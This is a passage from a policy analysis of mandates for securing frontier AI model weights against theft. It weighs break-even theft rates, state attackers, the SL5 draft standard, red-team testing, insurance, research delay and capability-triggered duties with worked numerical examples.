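| 3 months | $25 billion | 8% a year | $2.5 billion | 80% a year |
| 5 months | $42 billion | 5% a year | $4.2 billion | 48% a year |
| 22 months | $183 billion | 1% a year | $18 billion | 11% a year |

Here λ counts every theft of a model this dangerous, including thefts that lead to no attack, because L averages over all of them. With a short lead and a thief who keeps the copy secret, the mandate would break even only if thefts happened nearly every year. A spy agency has good reason to keep a stolen model to itself, so the 10% column may suit state thefts better. That column leaves out whatever the state gains by using the model.

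Open models could lag further behind on dangerous skills than on ordinary tasks if their developers withhold the riskiest models. If they don't, the harm happens anyway through open models, and a rule against stealing weights can't prevent it. Özcan and colleagues note that nobody can recall an open model after its release.

High running costs could also make stolen weights less valuable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training costs stop growing but the computing power needed to run a model grows a hundredfold. A thief who wanted to use the model as widely as its developer does would still pay most of the total cost. The saving from not training an equivalent model would also fall by a factor of about four each year. This weakens the commercial motive for theft more than the terrorist motive, because a small group planning one attack may need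 far fewer answers than a company with millions of customers.

### How much theft could a mandate prevent?

There appears to be no measured value of R for protecting model weights. In the earlier example, criminals and insiders account for 30% of the expected loss and states for 70%, and the measures stop four-fifths of the losses from criminals and insiders. To reach R = 50%, they must also stop 37% of the losses from states:

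0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.5.

If they stop no state thefts, R is 24%, and the break-even rate for a $100 billion loss doubles to about 4% a year.

State attackers are very hard to stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), plans for an attack that resembles 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. In *Security*, a talk given when OpenAI's o3 was a recent model, the leader of the task force that produced the draft said that leading developers were not protected against states that made them a priority target. Brundage gives examples of what such attackers have done: Chinese hackers stole millions of US security clearance applications, and Israel and the United States sabotaged a heavily guarded Iranian uranium plant.

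The draft standard would keep the weights in enclaves with no connection to outside networks, with a physical limit on outgoing data like the one RAND proposed. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their plan has gaps, because they do not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether long-distance links between data centres can withstand state attackers. The chips are another weakness, because some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor, and commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks.

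A mandate could still reduce theft by states without making it impossible. Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than building an equivalent one. He compares this with nuclear weapons, which governments guard so well that building one is usually better than stealing one. The comparison is encouraging for weights kept in a few places, though far fewer people need regular access to a warhead than to a leading AI model.

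Experts can suggest which measures to try first. *AI Security Priorities* reports rankings by more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research. They ranked confidential computing, which keeps weights protected inside the hardware while a model runs, fourth for importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. The top three measures for cost-effectiveness were a shared library of security tools and guidance, specifications for tests by hired attackers, and incident response plans. These rankings do not give a value for R. Three of the paper's authors also work for Irregular, which sells such attack tests, although RAND had independent reviewers check whether the method or recommendations favoured any author's interests.

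Tests by hired attackers come closer to measuring R. If the number of attempts and the loss from each success stay the same, R is the percentage fall in the attackers' success rate. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which US intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. If all 12 attacks over three years failed, the success rate could still be as high as 22%. If half of such attacks had succeeded before the mandate, this would suggest R was at least 56% against attackers of that kind. A real state attacker may have years to prepare and may choose a method the testers did not try.

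Insurance prices could provide another estimate. If an insurer charged $40 million a year to cover theft at one developer and $30 million at an otherwise identical one with better security, the discount would suggest that the better security removes about a quarter of the insured loss. But with no confirmed thefts, the insurer would have to base its prices on the same expert opinion and tests.

### Strong rules now, or evidence first?

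The case for acting now is that developers have too little reason to pay for protection themselves and that strong security takes years to build. Nevo argues that a developer bears only a fraction of the harm from a compromised system. Mitch and colleagues describe a strong mandate that could include in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports, government attempts to break in, and the power to suspend a developer's operations. They think it may be warranted if officials believe frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, but that a more moderate view of the risk may justify lighter rules. The choice therefore depends heavily on λL, the quantity officials know least about.

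Opponents argue that strong security would slow research and still fail to stop state attackers. A delay could easily cost more than the security measures. Nevo cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI will raise annual world output by $7 trillion over a decade. If that gain builds up evenly and a mandate delays the whole process by a week, the world loses about $13 billion a year for the rest of the decade. Adding this to the $1 billion cost raises the break-even rate for a $100 billion loss from 2% to 29% a year.

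That calculation overstates the cost, because much of the gain would come from businesses learning to use existing models, and better protection for new weights need not delay that. If only a tenth of the gain depended on the newest models, the break-even rate would be about 5%. The objection is therefore strong against rules that slow all research, but much weaker against rules that restrict direct access to the weights. Brundage accepts that trying to protect everything could destroy the advantage that protection is meant to preserve. He favours concentrating on weights and sharing the cost of new security tools between governments and companies.

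Others want better evidence before governments impose expensive duties. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a technology investor, who wants officials to establish what risks AI adds to existing computer systems before they create new rules. Casper and colleagues reply that waiting can make evidence harder to obtain, because companies choose what to disclose. They want the first rules to help officials identify and study risks. Reporting and audits fit this approach, and they can pay for themselves without preventing many thefts. If the expected loss is $2 billion a year, a reporting duty that costs $20 million breaks even if it reduces that loss by 1%.

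In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks. An insurer could inspect developers, charge careless ones more, refuse cover to those without basic protections, and pay for safety research. Insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer pays for part of the damage. Trout expects insurance to reduce harm overall when companies would otherwise take too little care, for example because they could never pay for a catastrophe, and when the insurer has enough reason and skill to supervise them.

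A broad requirement might fail because competing insurers could underprice the risk or settle for box-checking. Trout would instead have a few large developers insure catastrophic risks through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own together. A developer would not be allowed to rely solely on an insurer of its own. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from more demand for AI insurance.)

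A cap on payouts weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent the worst cases. Suppose a theft would cause $1 trillion of harm at a rate of 0.2% a year, but the policy pays at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $20 million, so it would have little financial reason to demand $1 billion of extra security. Insurance also covers harm to others only if the developer is legally liable, and liability may be hard to establish after a foreign agency steals a model in secret.

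### Duties that begin when the risk rises

Staged duties would let officials avoid paying for the strongest security before models are dangerous enough to justify it. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Buildings and secure chips take years, so that work has to start early. Nevo similarly recommends developing the tools first and deciding later where to use them. Small secure facilities could serve as test sites and, in an emergency, house models that turn out to be dangerous after training.

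Suppose the expected loss is $1 billion a year with today's models and $10 billion a year after models cross a capability threshold. A full duty costs $1 billion a year and halves the expected loss, so it has a net cost of $500 million a year before the threshold and a net benefit of $4 billion a year afterwards. Preparation costs $100 million a year until models cross the threshold. The table shows total undiscounted net benefits over ten years, assuming the full duty's costs and protection begin at the same time.

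| When models cross the threshold | Full duty from the start | Prepare, then comply within six months | No preparation, three years to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | $26.5 billion | $25.7 billion | $16 billion |
| After 8 years | $4 billion | $5.2 billion | $0 |
| Not within ten years | −$5 billion | −$1 billion | $0 |

Preparation does nearly as well as the full duty if the danger comes early, and it wastes much less money if the danger never comes. Its main weakness is the six months without protection, which cost $2 billion. Officials could avoid that gap by setting the trigger at a lower capability level, so that developers finish the work before models become dangerous. In the first row, this would raise the net benefit to $27.7 billion.

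A capability trigger works only if officials can tell when a model has reached it. Anterola and colleagues found that leading developers define their thresholds differently and often rely on private tests, which makes outside checks difficult. A developer facing a $1 billion duty would also have a reason to find that its model fell just short of the threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit. For hacking, auditors could use tests such as a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. For biological risks, the researchers think better evidence has to come first.

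Officials could instead wait for a theft before imposing the full duty. At a rate of 2% a year, there is an 18% chance of at least one theft in ten years, and more than 90% of the expected thefts would be first thefts, which would happen before the duty took effect. The duty would also be in force for less than 10% of the time on average, so its expected costs would fall in the same proportion as its benefits. Waiting would improve the ratio of benefits to costs only if the first theft showed that the rate was higher than officials had thought, and that theft could cause $1 trillion of harm. Failed attempts and successful test attacks could provide some of the same information earlier.
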